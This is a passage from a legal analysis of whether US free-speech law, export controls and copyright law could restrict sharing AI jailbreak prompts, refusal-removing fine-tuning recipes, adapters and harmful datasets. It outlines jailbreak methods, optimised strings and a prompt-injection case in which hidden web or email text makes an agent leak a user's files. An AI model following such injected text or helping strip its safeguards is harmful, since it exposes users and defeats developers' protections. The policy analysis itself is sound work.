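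An optimised string is a jailbreak that a program found by trying many combinations of characters and keeping those that made a model comply. It can look like random words and punctuation, and even the person who ran the search may not know why it works. Posted on its own, such a string is close to purely functional code. A researcher who prints it in a paper has a much stronger claim that it is speech, because it gives other researchers evidence they can check. The Third Circuit's focus on the particular use of the code allows the two situations to be treated differently. However, a regulator would gain little from the difference, because an attacker can copy the string from the paper.

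The recipe's training script would probably qualify as speech, but its author would have to explain why. In the Sixth Circuit, she could cite *Junger* and point out that the script is source code. In the Third Circuit, she would need to explain that other programmers read the script, learn from its comments and use it to check her results. If she sold it as a one-click tool for people who never open the file, the government could compare it to the currency-trading software in *Corley*.

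A harmful dataset is harder to classify. Each answer in it may be ordinary prose, but few people read thousands of training examples, and the author may have written them only to change a model. A judge might still hesitate to hold that a text loses coverage because a computer usually processes it in bulk, since that is also true of much of the internet. The argument for coverage is strongest when the answers contain real information, so a dataset that explains how to make a toxin could have a better claim than one whose answers are empty phrases of agreement. The government would also have a much stronger reason to restrict the toxin dataset.

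The adapter, a file of trained add-on weights, has the weakest claim to First Amendment protection because people use it to change what a model does, not to read it. An export rule limited to adapters and altered models was also the easiest to draft, so both constitutional and practical considerations favor that rule.

The evaluator hardly needs the test, because she writes her questions and marking key in prose for another expert, who has to understand them to use them properly.

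### Is a prompt addressed to people or to a machine?

The best argument for covering the posted prompt is that ordinary language should not lose its status as speech because machines can follow it. The judges in *Corley* noted in 2001 that some programs could already turn an English description into source code, and they expected computers to become increasingly able to carry out instructions written for people. Even if the resulting program were not speech, they wrote, the prose instructions would clearly be protected. Language models can now act on almost any written instruction. If that were enough to remove coverage, a cake recipe would become less protected once a kitchen robot could follow it, even though its wording had not changed.

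The best argument on the other side is that a posted jailbreak prompt is written only for the model. Many jailbreaks address the model as "you" and make little sense as a message to the person who copies them. That person can use the prompt without understanding it, agreeing with it or even reading it. The *Corley* judges treated code differently from recipes because a recipe does nothing until a person understands it and acts on it. By that reasoning, a jailbreak belongs with code even though it is in English. The currency-trading case also shows that English words can fall outside the First Amendment when the people who supply them want others to follow them mechanically.

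Much of this disagreement goes away if a court separates typing a jailbreak from posting one. Typing it into a chatbot gives a computer a command, which is not speech in the Second Circuit, while posting it on a forum tells other people how to get past a model's safeguards. The rules restrict sharing, so they mostly affect people who post. A court would therefore probably find that the First Amendment covers the posted prompt, and would consider how easily the prompt works when deciding how much protection it gets.

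Someone who writes a jailbreak prompt could strengthen her position by explaining why it works and what developers should learn from it. In the Third Circuit, she would probably have to include a similar explanation in a complaint anyway. But a court might protect the explanation more than the prompt, letting her publish the explanation while upholding a restriction on the prompt's exact wording. Corley was similarly free to write about DVD encryption after he had to take down the decryption program.

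### Whether model weights are speech

A rule on fine-tuning recipes might also cover the models people fine-tune with them. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the model's weights. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, and their paper looks for ways to restrict dangerous models without having the restrictions struck down in court.

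Mark and Scher's argument depends on whether people or machines read the material. Engineers write training algorithms in programming languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and study them in graduate courses. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. The weights serve as instructions to a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code. They give the example of a skyscraper, where the architectural plans are partly expressive but the plans for the lift shafts and foundations are functional. Engineers also use these functional plans to communicate ideas, but Mark and Scher don't think this entitles the plans to First Amendment protection.

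Mark and Scher wrongly claim, in support of their argument, that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel expressed no opinion on it, as Krause notes, and the Second Circuit accepted in *Corley* that object code can be speech. So if weights are like object code, that similarity settles less than Mark and Scher suggest.

A developer who publishes weights has two other replies. The first is that researchers do study them. Some try to work out what particular parts of a model do, and others compare a model before and after fine-tuning to see what changed. They need the weights because they could not run these analyses on a description. Under *Corley*, it might be enough that a skilled reader can learn something from a file. The Third Circuit requires more than the capacity to communicate, so a developer there would have to show that she published the weights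 for this kind of use. That would be fairly easy for a university laboratory that releases an altered model alongside a paper, but much harder for an anonymous user who uploads the same model for people who want uncensored answers.

The second reply is that a model's whole function is to produce language. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics could raise this against their skyscraper comparison, since a building's foundations don't produce language. A developer chooses what a model should discuss and what it should refuse, and a person who fine-tunes it to stop refusing makes a different choice. Blackman and Flores quote a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote that an algorithm may "simply implement" people's expressive choices, but in the same opinion she doubted that this would hold if a company handed its decisions to an AI model. Someone who writes a recipe for removing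 refusals wholesale also makes few choices about particular messages and leaves those choices to whoever uses the model next.

The claim that algorithms are protected looks less secure since the Third Circuit's ruling, five months after the paper. In that circuit, code is no longer protected just because Python is readable text. Mark and Scher had already recognised that context might matter, because courts could view a company's private training code differently from code that a professor publishes and discusses.

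### Whether a model's answers are speech

If a model's answers are speech, a rule that stops people from getting them might need a First Amendment justification even when the jailbreak itself is not speech. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect text that a person creates with a model, just as they protect a painting made with a brush, but do not expect courts to treat a model as a speaker with its own rights.

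One objection to the comparison with a paintbrush is that a painter controls each stroke, while a user may get something quite different from what she asked for. Mark and Scher reply that a user can still intend to say something with an unpredictable tool. That seems right for someone who uses a model to draft a political leaflet. It is less convincing for someone who asks a jailbroken model how to make a toxin, because she only wants to find something out and isn't trying to say anything.

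Her better argument is based on the rights of listeners. Mark and Scher cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its authors have no First Amendment rights. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model is a speaker, because the person reading its answer is a listener. Mark and Scher reply that a listener needs speech to listen to, and that hearing a tree fall does not turn the crash into speech. They think someone must have intended to communicate.

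The comparison with a tree is unfair to the listener's side, since a falling tree gives no one an explanation they can use. But the case for treating all information as speech has also weakened. The challengers in the New Jersey case made that argument and lost. Step-by-step instructions that a user follows without thinking might also resemble an aeronautical chart more than a book.

Another view is that the company behind the model is the speaker, because it trained the model to answer in certain ways. But a jailbreak's author gets an answer the company tried to prevent, so she can hardly claim that it expresses the company's views. The company might also argue that its safeguards are expressive choices, and that a rule against jailbreaks helps it control its own speech.

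The Supreme Court has not decided any of these points about AI models. Among the three running examples, they matter most for the fine-tuning recipe, because a regulator could target the altered model as well as the text that explains how to make it. The person who wrote the posted prompt and the evaluator can rely mainly on being people writing to other people.

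## The tests a restriction on sharing would have to pass

Even if a court finds that the First Amendment covers a jailbreak prompt or a fine-tuning recipe, it can still uphold a restriction on it, as the Second Circuit did with the DVD program in *Corley*. The government's burden depends mainly on what the rule targets, whether it takes effect before or after publication, and what the speaker knew or intended.

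### Content or function

The government would ask for intermediate scrutiny, using the argument about function that succeeded in *Corley*. More recent Supreme Court decisions make that argument harder to apply to human-readable text.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a law that makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations "material support", which includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. The justices disagreed, because whether the group could speak to the PKK depended on what it said. The law banned advice based on specialised knowledge but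 allowed general information.

A rule on jailbreaks would make much the same distinction. It would let an author explain in general terms why safeguards fail but forbid giving readers a prompt that works, so an official would have to read the text to know whether the rule applied.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) weakened the government's position further. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law, and Colorado argued that her therapy was conduct because it was a treatment. The justices held, eight to one, that it was speech and sent the case back for more rigorous review. They also described the standard in *Holder* as strict scrutiny, though the 2010 opinion had called it only "more demanding".

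Under *Chiles*, a law that restricts speech can in two situations avoid strict scrutiny as a regulation of conduct. The speech may be closely tied to a separate unlawful act, as an offer to sell contraband is. Or the law may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A ban on outdoor fires, for example, also stops a protester from burning a flag.

A jailbreak rule doesn't fit either description easily. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity breaks the company's terms of use but not necessarily any criminal law. Congress could make it a crime to bypass a model's safeguards, much as the DVD law bans bypassing copy protection and distributing tools to do it. A ban on posting jailbreaks would then be tied to an unlawful act, but a judge might suspect that Congress had invented the crime to justify restricting speech. The comparison with outdoor fires fits an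 adapter, which almost nobody reads, better than a prompt, whose wording is the reason for the rule.

The Supreme Court did apply intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld a law that effectively banned the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The law's purpose was content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users, whatever those users watched or said.

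The justices also noted that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech, but a jailbreak's author could escape a jailbreak rule by deleting a few words, which suggests that such a rule is content-based. The opinion cites the material-support law as one that regulates speech by its "function or purpose", and contrasts it with a content-neutral law.

Despite that example, two rulings from 2022 give the government a reasonable argument about training scripts and a better one about adapters. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising*, a case about billboards, the Supreme Court said that considering function or purpose does not always make a law content-based. The D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to the copyright law behind *Corley*, writing in a passage that Mark and Scher quote that expressive activity was "not the statute's target".

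Drafting the rule narrowly could make strict scrutiny more likely. The hypothetical exception for published jailbreaks covers only those that produce help with weapons or cyberattacks, so it depends on the subject of a model's answers. A rule against every jailbreak, including those that only make a chatbot swear, would look more neutral, but it would restrict far more speech for a much weaker reason.

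In a separate opinion in *Chiles*, Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the Court has often applied less demanding review to laws that depend on content but not on viewpoint and pose no real risk of suppressing ideas. Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint, whereas a jailbreak rule would apply equally to admirers and critics of AI companies. However, a working jailbreak can be the best evidence that a company's safety claims are false. A rule that let the company advertise its safeguards but stopped a critic from demonstrating the flaw would carry some risk of suppressing ideas.

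A court would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny to a rule on the posted prompt or the recipe's written explanation, and intermediate scrutiny to a rule on adapters. It could apply either standard to a rule on the training script.

### What the government would have to prove

Strict scrutiny usually defeats a law, but the material-support law survived in *Holder* by six votes to three. The justices all agreed that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest, but they disagreed about whether the government needed to ban peaceful advice. The majority accepted that any help can free a group's resources for violence, make the group look legitimate and strain relations with allies such as Turkey. It also accepted that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time before new attacks.

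The majority did not require proof that this particular advice would lead to violence. It wrote that conclusions about national security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not shown that banning the teaching of lawful political methods would serve its interest in fighting terrorism.

That deference would help BIS, since the evidence on how much jailbreaks add to attackers' abilities is thin and contested. But the majority deferred to the government on the facts, not on what the First Amendment means. It also relied on several limits in the law:

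- The ban applied only to help for groups the government had publicly named, and a named group could go to court to challenge its listing.
- Congress had narrowed the definitions after lower courts found them vague, and had exempted medicine and religious materials.
- Americans could still say anything they liked in support of the PKK, provided they did so independently of it.

The last limit matters most here. The majority wrote that it "in no way" suggested that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the government showed that the speech helped terrorists. The person who posted the jailbreak prompt spoke independently because she had no connection to anyone who might misuse it.

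Mark and Scher think the decision would help the government restrict the release of dangerous open-weight models. They argue that such a model would save attackers resources, just as training them does, and that the justices accepted harms that had not yet happened as a justification. They are right about future harms, but the decision supports them less than they suggest, because a developer who publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group.

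Preventing biological attacks or serious cyberattacks would surely count as a compelling interest. The government would have more trouble showing that a restriction on authors is narrowly tailored. For a closed model, a judge might ask why the government restricted what other people may say without first requiring the developer to fix reported jailbreaks. Developers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the government has a stronger case for restricting fine-tuning recipes than jailbreak prompts.

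The availability of jailbreaks from other countries would also weaken the government's case, though not decisively. Mark and Scher point out that a law does not have to be perfectly tailored, and the Supreme Court said in the TikTok case that the government does not have to address every part of a problem at once. Even EFF, which opposes export controls on AI models, accepts that the cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify "limited regulations".

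Intermediate scrutiny would not require the government to choose the least restrictive rule. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court asked whether the government would achieve its aim less effectively without the law, and whether the law burdened substantially more speech than necessary. A rule restricting the sharing of adapters that exceed a tested threshold for harmful answers could plausibly pass.

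BIS would still need evidence to justify a restriction. The TikTok decision relied on the app's enormous reach and a record of years of data collection by China, and the justices stressed that their holding was narrow. For adapters, BIS could measure how much more an altered model helps with dangerous tasks than the original model and other tools an attacker could use.

### Stopping publication in advance

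A rule that stops publication in advance must also overcome a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 1971, when the government tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, and held that the government had not justified the restraint.

Courts and scholars have since relied on Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the governing test, although only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion.

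Eight years later, a federal judge decided that a magazine article met that test. The article, written by Howard Morland for the political monthly *The Progressive*, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued an injunction on 26 March to keep the article out of print while the case continued.

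According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of free-speech law, very few American courts have ever blocked a publication like this. Another entry quotes Warren's comparison of the two mistakes he could make: wrongly ruling against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", but wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Fifth Circuit later compared possible mistakes in a similar way when it refused to let Defense Distributed post its gun files.

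The injunction soon became hard to defend. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter with no connection to the magazine spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. In a recording from MPR (1979), the editor of *The Progressive* said that his lawyers had submitted the article as evidence, but that the court order barred him even from saying whether it was accurate. In June, Warren held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the injunction and denied the request in a second ruling, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

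That September the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case before any appeals court decided whether Warren had been right. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Morland's article appeared in November.

A similar order against the posted prompt would be hard to justify. Any damage would depend on how a model responds and what a reader then does, and a patch could limit it. As in Morland's case, a substitute might appear while the order was in force. The order might also prevent the author from telling customers which product was unsafe or how.

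Damage from publishing the fine-tuning recipe could be irreparable, but it would be direct and immediate only if the model could already give an attacker important help unavailable elsewhere. The evaluator's marking key is the text most like Morland's article, if it contains unpublished instructions for making a dangerous toxin, but she does not want to publish it.

Mark and Scher think Congress could pass a secrecy law for AI research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but they think a court would uphold an order enforcing it only with hard evidence of danger. Warren at least had a specific statute about a weapon whose effects everyone knew. BIS has no comparable statute for information about AI safeguards.

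### Punishing people after they publish

If the government punishes an author after publication, it avoids the presumption against prior restraints but still needs a constitutionally valid reason. One possible reason is that the author encouraged crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

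A jailbreak post would rarely meet the *Brandenburg* test. Its author usually doesn't urge anyone to act, and a reader who misuses the prompt may do so months later. But *Brandenburg* concerned advocacy, so it doesn't fully settle what the government may do about instructions.

The leading case on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 a contract killer murdered two women and a child after studying *Hit Man*, a manual for hired killers. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding the murders. For the purposes of the ruling, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals and known they would use the book. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, held that the First Amendment did not prevent a trial, and the publisher later settled.

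*Rice* would help a prosecutor who found messages in which the prompt's author said she wanted to help people build weapons. Without such evidence it would help much less, because few publishers will concede, as the one in *Rice* did, that they intended to help criminals. The posted prompt also teaches readers nothing about weapons, unlike *Hit Man*, the book in that case, which taught them how to kill.

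Congress dealt with instructions more directly in a 1999 law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which covers information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. The law makes it a crime to distribute such information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person while knowing that the person intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

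The law could cover a dataset that explains how to make a toxin weapon, if its author had the necessary intent or knowledge. It probably doesn't cover the posted prompt, because a method for getting past a chatbot's safeguards is not information about making a weapon. It does not cover instructions for most cyberattacks either. Congress could amend it to include text that someone distributes to get weapon-making information from an AI model, and keep the same requirements for intent or knowledge.

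The Supreme Court showed how much those requirements matter in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had defrauded immigrants by promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to enter or stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might have applied to a grandmother who told her undocumented family that she hoped they would stay. The justices voted seven to two to uphold it, but read it to cover only people who ask for or help with a specific violation and intend to bring it about.

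### Why intent does so much of the work

The wording of a jailbreak often doesn't show whether its author is doing something wrong, because a security researcher, a journalist and a criminal could all post the same paragraph. An intent requirement lets the law treat them differently without asking officials to decide which texts are too dangerous to publish. It also ties the speech to a crime, which is a reason for less demanding review under *Chiles*.

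Knowledge can serve the same purpose when the speaker is helping a particular person. The plaintiffs in *Holder* argued that the government should have to prove intent to further terrorism. The majority answered that Congress required only knowledge that the group was on the government's list or had engaged in terrorism. That made sense because the plaintiffs had chosen whom to train.

Knowledge of possible misuse is a poor test for a public post. Anyone who publishes a serious security flaw knows that some reader may misuse it, so a rule based on that knowledge would make almost every such publication a crime. To distinguish criminals from researchers, the government would have to show that the author wanted to help people commit crimes. Prosecutors might find evidence of that intent in her messages, her advertising or her answers to readers who described a criminal plan, but they might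 find none if she posted anonymously and without comment.

Eugene Volokh doubts that intent is the right test for published material. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), he points out that a text is equally useful to criminals whatever its author intended, and that juries may have to guess at motives. He would generally protect crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions. The government could punish people who give information to a few recipients they know are likely to use it for crime. It could also restrict material with almost no lawful use, and material that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

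Volokh's approach would protect most jailbreak posts, because developers and researchers can use them too. An adapter that only removes refusals about biological weapons would be harder to defend. His exception for extraordinary harm could cover a recipe for a model that could give decisive help with a pandemic weapon, even if the recipe's author meant well. His approach is a scholar's proposal that the Supreme Court has not adopted.

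### Four ways to restrict sharing

The table shows which of the three running examples each design would restrict if Congress or BIS wrote a rule that covers this kind of text.

| Design | Posted prompt | Fine-tuning recipe | Evaluator's prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish | Yes, before the author posts it | Yes, before the author posts it | No, because she shares it privately |
| Ban on public posting | Yes | Yes, if the author posts it | No |
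| Ban on knowingly helping a wrongdoer | No, unless the author also helps a particular person | Yes, if the author knows what the recipient plans | No |
| Limit on private transfers to listed foreign parties | No | Yes, if the recipient is on the list | Only if her colleague or his employer is on the list |

The best argument for requiring a licence to publish is that punishing an author afterwards can't take a recipe back from the people who copied it. The strongest objection is that an official would decide which research the public may read, which the rule against prior restraints exists to prevent. Even with the *Freedman* safeguards, the government would have to show that a particular text is dangerous enough to suppress.

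The hypothetical exception would probably fail if BIS used it to require licenses for posted prompts, because its coverage would change with every patch and extend to newspapers that quote a prompt. A court might strike down that part but uphold a license requirement for adapters, if it saw them as tools and BIS had set a fixed test. A license requirement for the fine-tuning recipe's explanation would probably fail too, but the government would have a reasonable chance of defending one for the dataset and script if the model were exceptionally dangerous.

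Under a ban on public posting, an author would not need permission before publishing, and the government would have to prove its case to a jury afterwards. Supporters could compare the ban to the copyright law in *Corley*. The main objection is that it would punish independent speech, which the majority in *Holder* was careful to exclude from its ruling. The threat of prison might also deter as many cautious researchers from publishing as a licensing requirement would.

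If Congress turned the hypothetical exception into a ban with no intent requirement, a court would probably strike it down as applied to plain-English prompts. The ban would apply equally to a criminal, a reporter and a researcher whose report the developer had ignored. Congress could tailor the ban more narrowly by adding a defence for people who first gave the developer a fair opportunity to fix the problem. For adapters and complete altered models, the ban would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny.

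The ban would be much easier to defend if it covered only people who intend to help someone commit a serious crime. A court would probably uphold that version, even for prompts, if prosecutors had to prove a specific criminal purpose. The posted prompt's author would then be safe unless the government had evidence of such a purpose, so many harmful posts would stay legal.

**A ban on knowingly helping an identified wrongdoer** has the strongest constitutional basis, since it resembles both section 842(p) and the ordinary law of aiding a crime. Suppose a customer tells the recipe's author that he wants an unrestricted model to help him poison a water supply, and she sends him the files. Her explanation may be speech, but she has also knowingly assisted a planned crime.

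The best argument against the ban is that knowledge can be ambiguous. People say alarming things online as jokes, and a researcher may talk to criminals to study them. Congress could deal with this by requiring actual knowledge of a planned offence instead of suspicion. A court would very probably uphold such a law. It wouldn't stop an attacker from using a prompt found on a public forum, but it also wouldn't interfere with the evaluator's work.

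**A limit on private transfers to listed foreign parties** is the closest of the four designs to ordinary export control. Lower courts have long allowed prosecutions for sending technical data abroad, as the Ninth Circuit did in Edler's case. In a 2008 case that Mark and Scher cite, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the trial judge let the prosecution go ahead.

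The best-known case about a researcher is *United States v. Roth* (2011). John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma devices. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from the project and took some of it to China. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction and four-year sentence. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew he was acting illegally, but not that he knew the data was on the Munitions List.

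These cases help the government less than their outcomes suggest. Roth's appeal concerned the export rules and his state of mind, not the First Amendment. His data also came from a military project, while the recipe may come from published work on a general-purpose model. *Holder* is better authority for the government because this design, like the law in that case, restricts help to named foreign groups and leaves people free to publish. The Supreme Court has said that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but that would not be enough to justify the restriction, because an American sender does have them.

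A ban on sharing with a short list of terrorist groups and weapons programmes would probably survive a court challenge, especially if senders were liable only when they knew who the recipient was. A long list that included ordinary universities would be harder to defend. The majority in *Holder* relied on evidence that the PKK was violent and that help of any kind would strengthen it, and a court might not assume the same of every laboratory in a listed university. The court would also take into account whether a listed party could challenge its listing in court.

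The evaluator could send her prompts to a British colleague at an unlisted institute without asking BIS, unless another rule applied. If he moved to a listed university, the government could probably stop her from sending a marking key with unpublished details about a toxin. A ban on sending the questions that reveal nothing would be harder to justify.

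## Rules for exploits, hacking tools and abuse manuals

Governments already restrict other material for getting past protections, including code that exploits software flaws and programs that unlock films. Some also ban manuals for abusing children. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before chatbots existed, so the rules are mainly useful as examples of how such restrictions work in practice. One recent British law, aimed at AI models that generate images of child sexual abuse, is worded broadly enough to cover some prompts.

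### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States, that agree on common lists of items to control. Each country then writes the entries into its own law. In December 2013, the group added entries on "intrusion software" after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The definition has two parts. The software must avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat "protective countermeasures", which are techniques to ensure that code runs safely. It must also take or change data on a device, or alter a program's normal path so that it runs instructions from outside.

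In 2013 the entries covered equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and technology for developing it. They do not control intrusion software itself, so governments could control the tools a spyware company uses to build and operate its spyware without treating everyone with an infected laptop as an exporter.

The technology entry alarmed security researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain how to exploit it before the company can fix it, and that explanation may also count as technology for developing intrusion software.

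In May 2015 BIS proposed American rules that would have required a licence to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. It planned to refuse licences by default for items with zero-day capabilities, meaning attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its staff around the world discuss flaws in emails, chats and code reviews. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rules.

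The exclusion for published information did little to help, because careful researchers keep a flaw secret until there is a patch. Someone who posted an exploit online without warning would have needed no licence, while someone who privately told a foreign manufacturer about it might have needed one. Much the same applies today to someone who posts a jailbreak prompt online and an evaluator who reports one privately.

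BIS never completed the 2015 proposal. The United States instead renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means giving the people responsible for dealing with an attack, or for coordinating that work, the information they need. The members also narrowed the entries on operating and communicating with intrusion software to cover only command and control.

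The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the revised entries into American law almost four years later, in *Information Security Controls* (2021). The new controls took effect on 7 March 2022, after a delay of about six weeks (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets people send the controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence.

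Exporters cannot use ACE for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, or for most government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Private users in China and Russia can receive items under ACE only in a few situations, such as vulnerability disclosure. Nobody may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will attack a system without its owner's permission.

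BIS emphasises that the exception covers most destinations, while DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls it "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. Both descriptions are fair, because the list of excluded countries is manageable but an exporter still has to find out whether a recipient counts as a government user and what it plans to do.

### Whether a jailbreak is intrusion software

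A jailbreak meets parts of the definition. A filter that screens prompts is arguably a monitoring tool, since it is software that watches what a system is doing, and a disguised request avoids detection by that filter. Refusal training fits less well as a protective countermeasure. The definition's examples include sandboxing, which confines untrusted code to a closed space, and training a model to decline requests does nothing similar.

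The second part of the definition is a bigger obstacle. A model runs the same program in the same way for a jailbreak as for any other prompt, so the jailbreak doesn't change the program's execution path. The user does receive data from a computer, but so does everyone who asks a chatbot a question. A plain-English prompt is probably not software in the first place.

Prompt injection comes closer to what the entries cover. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it follows them, perhaps by sending its user's private files to the attacker. The hidden text takes data from a victim's device and makes a program act on outside instructions. That text may still not be software, but a regulator who wanted to extend the entries to text would have a better case for starting with prompt injection than with chatbot jailbreaks.

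Even if a jailbreak were intrusion software, sending it abroad would not need a licence under these entries, because they cover the tools and technology for intrusion software, not the software itself. They would control something like the program FAR.AI built to recombine known jailbreaks into new ones. A written method for inventing jailbreaks could count as technology. The control would therefore affect research laboratories more than forum users, although either could avoid it by publishing the program or method.

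The entries probably do not cover the fine-tuning recipe either. A script that only stops a model from refusing is not specially designed to generate intrusion software, even if the altered model can write some. A script for training a model to produce malware that evades antivirus programs might meet that description, and a private copy could then need a licence or an exception.

### How much sharing the exemptions would free

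If the Bureau of Industry and Security created an entry for jailbreaks and copied into it the exemptions and License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) from its cybersecurity rules, anyone could report a jailbreak to the developer of the affected model in any country where ACE or the disclosure exemption applied. A private group of hobbyists could trade prompts with members in most of the world, as long as they had no reason to expect the prompts to be used in an attack. The rules would not cover a publicly posted prompt, because it would count as published information.

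The disclosure exemption would not cover the evaluator's message to her colleague, because he isn't responsible for fixing the model. She would have to rely on ACE, which would allow her to write to a British or Brazilian colleague at a private institute. If he worked for a government on the longer list, she would probably need a licence.

Disclosing a fine-tuning recipe to the developer is less useful, because no patch can stop the recipe from working. The developer might still use the information to make the next model harder to alter.

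Such an entry would leave most sharing free and restrict mainly private transfers to certain governments and to companies in rival countries. BIS aimed the 2021 rule at much the same recipients, as the title of its announcement, *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), suggests. Researchers could tolerate a jailbreak entry like this, but it would hardly affect the spread of jailbreaks among ordinary users. The American rule also came eight years after the first intrusion-software entries, following objections and renegotiation, whereas a jailbreak may stop working within days.

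### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision on AI testing

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which the studios used against the DVD program in *Corley*, bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also bans trafficking in circumvention tools, which means making them or offering them to others. The trafficking ban covers any tool that is designed mainly for circumvention, is marketed for that purpose, or has little other commercial use. It applies even if the supplier does not intend any copyright infringement.

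Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Librarian cannot exempt trafficking in the tools for breaking them, so a researcher with an exemption may be free to break a lock but not to give colleagues the tool.

In the rulemaking round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security companies asked for an exemption for testing generative AI systems for bias, harmful answers and similar faults. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing it, mainly because she thought section 1201 didn't restrict the research they described. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives her reasons, which the Librarian accepted.

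Perlmutter considered three barriers on hosted AI services:

- **Accounts.** A login screen does control access, but a banned researcher who opens a new account gives the system valid credentials. Most trial courts have held that this isn't circumvention, even if the user had no permission.
- **Rate limits.** These caps on how quickly a user can send requests don't require any information or process for access. They only require the user to wait.
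- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training don't work like a lock that opens for the right key, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" can pass through them.

Even if safeguards did count as an access control, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them, because no evidence showed that a model processes such a prompt differently from any other. She thought optimised strings came closest to traditional circumvention, but that they might not bypass the safety training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does.

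Perlmutter also rejected the argument about fine-tuning. She thought a model's safety training was unlikely to be an effective control on access, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken it. She found it unclear whether a user who gets past the safeguards gains access to any copyrighted work. A chatbot's user may never have access to the model itself.

In her view, the researchers' real difficulty was the companies' power over their own services. One study excluded Baidu's Ernie chatbot from its main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspended accounts. Midjourney, an image-generation company, twice banned a researcher who was investigating whether its model reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped either company from closing accounts.

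The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, disagreed in part, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). It believed that certain prompts could violate the ban on circumvention. It supported an exemption, giving weight to academics' statements that section 1201 was discouraging their work. Perlmutter wanted more concrete evidence that the statute had stopped anyone.

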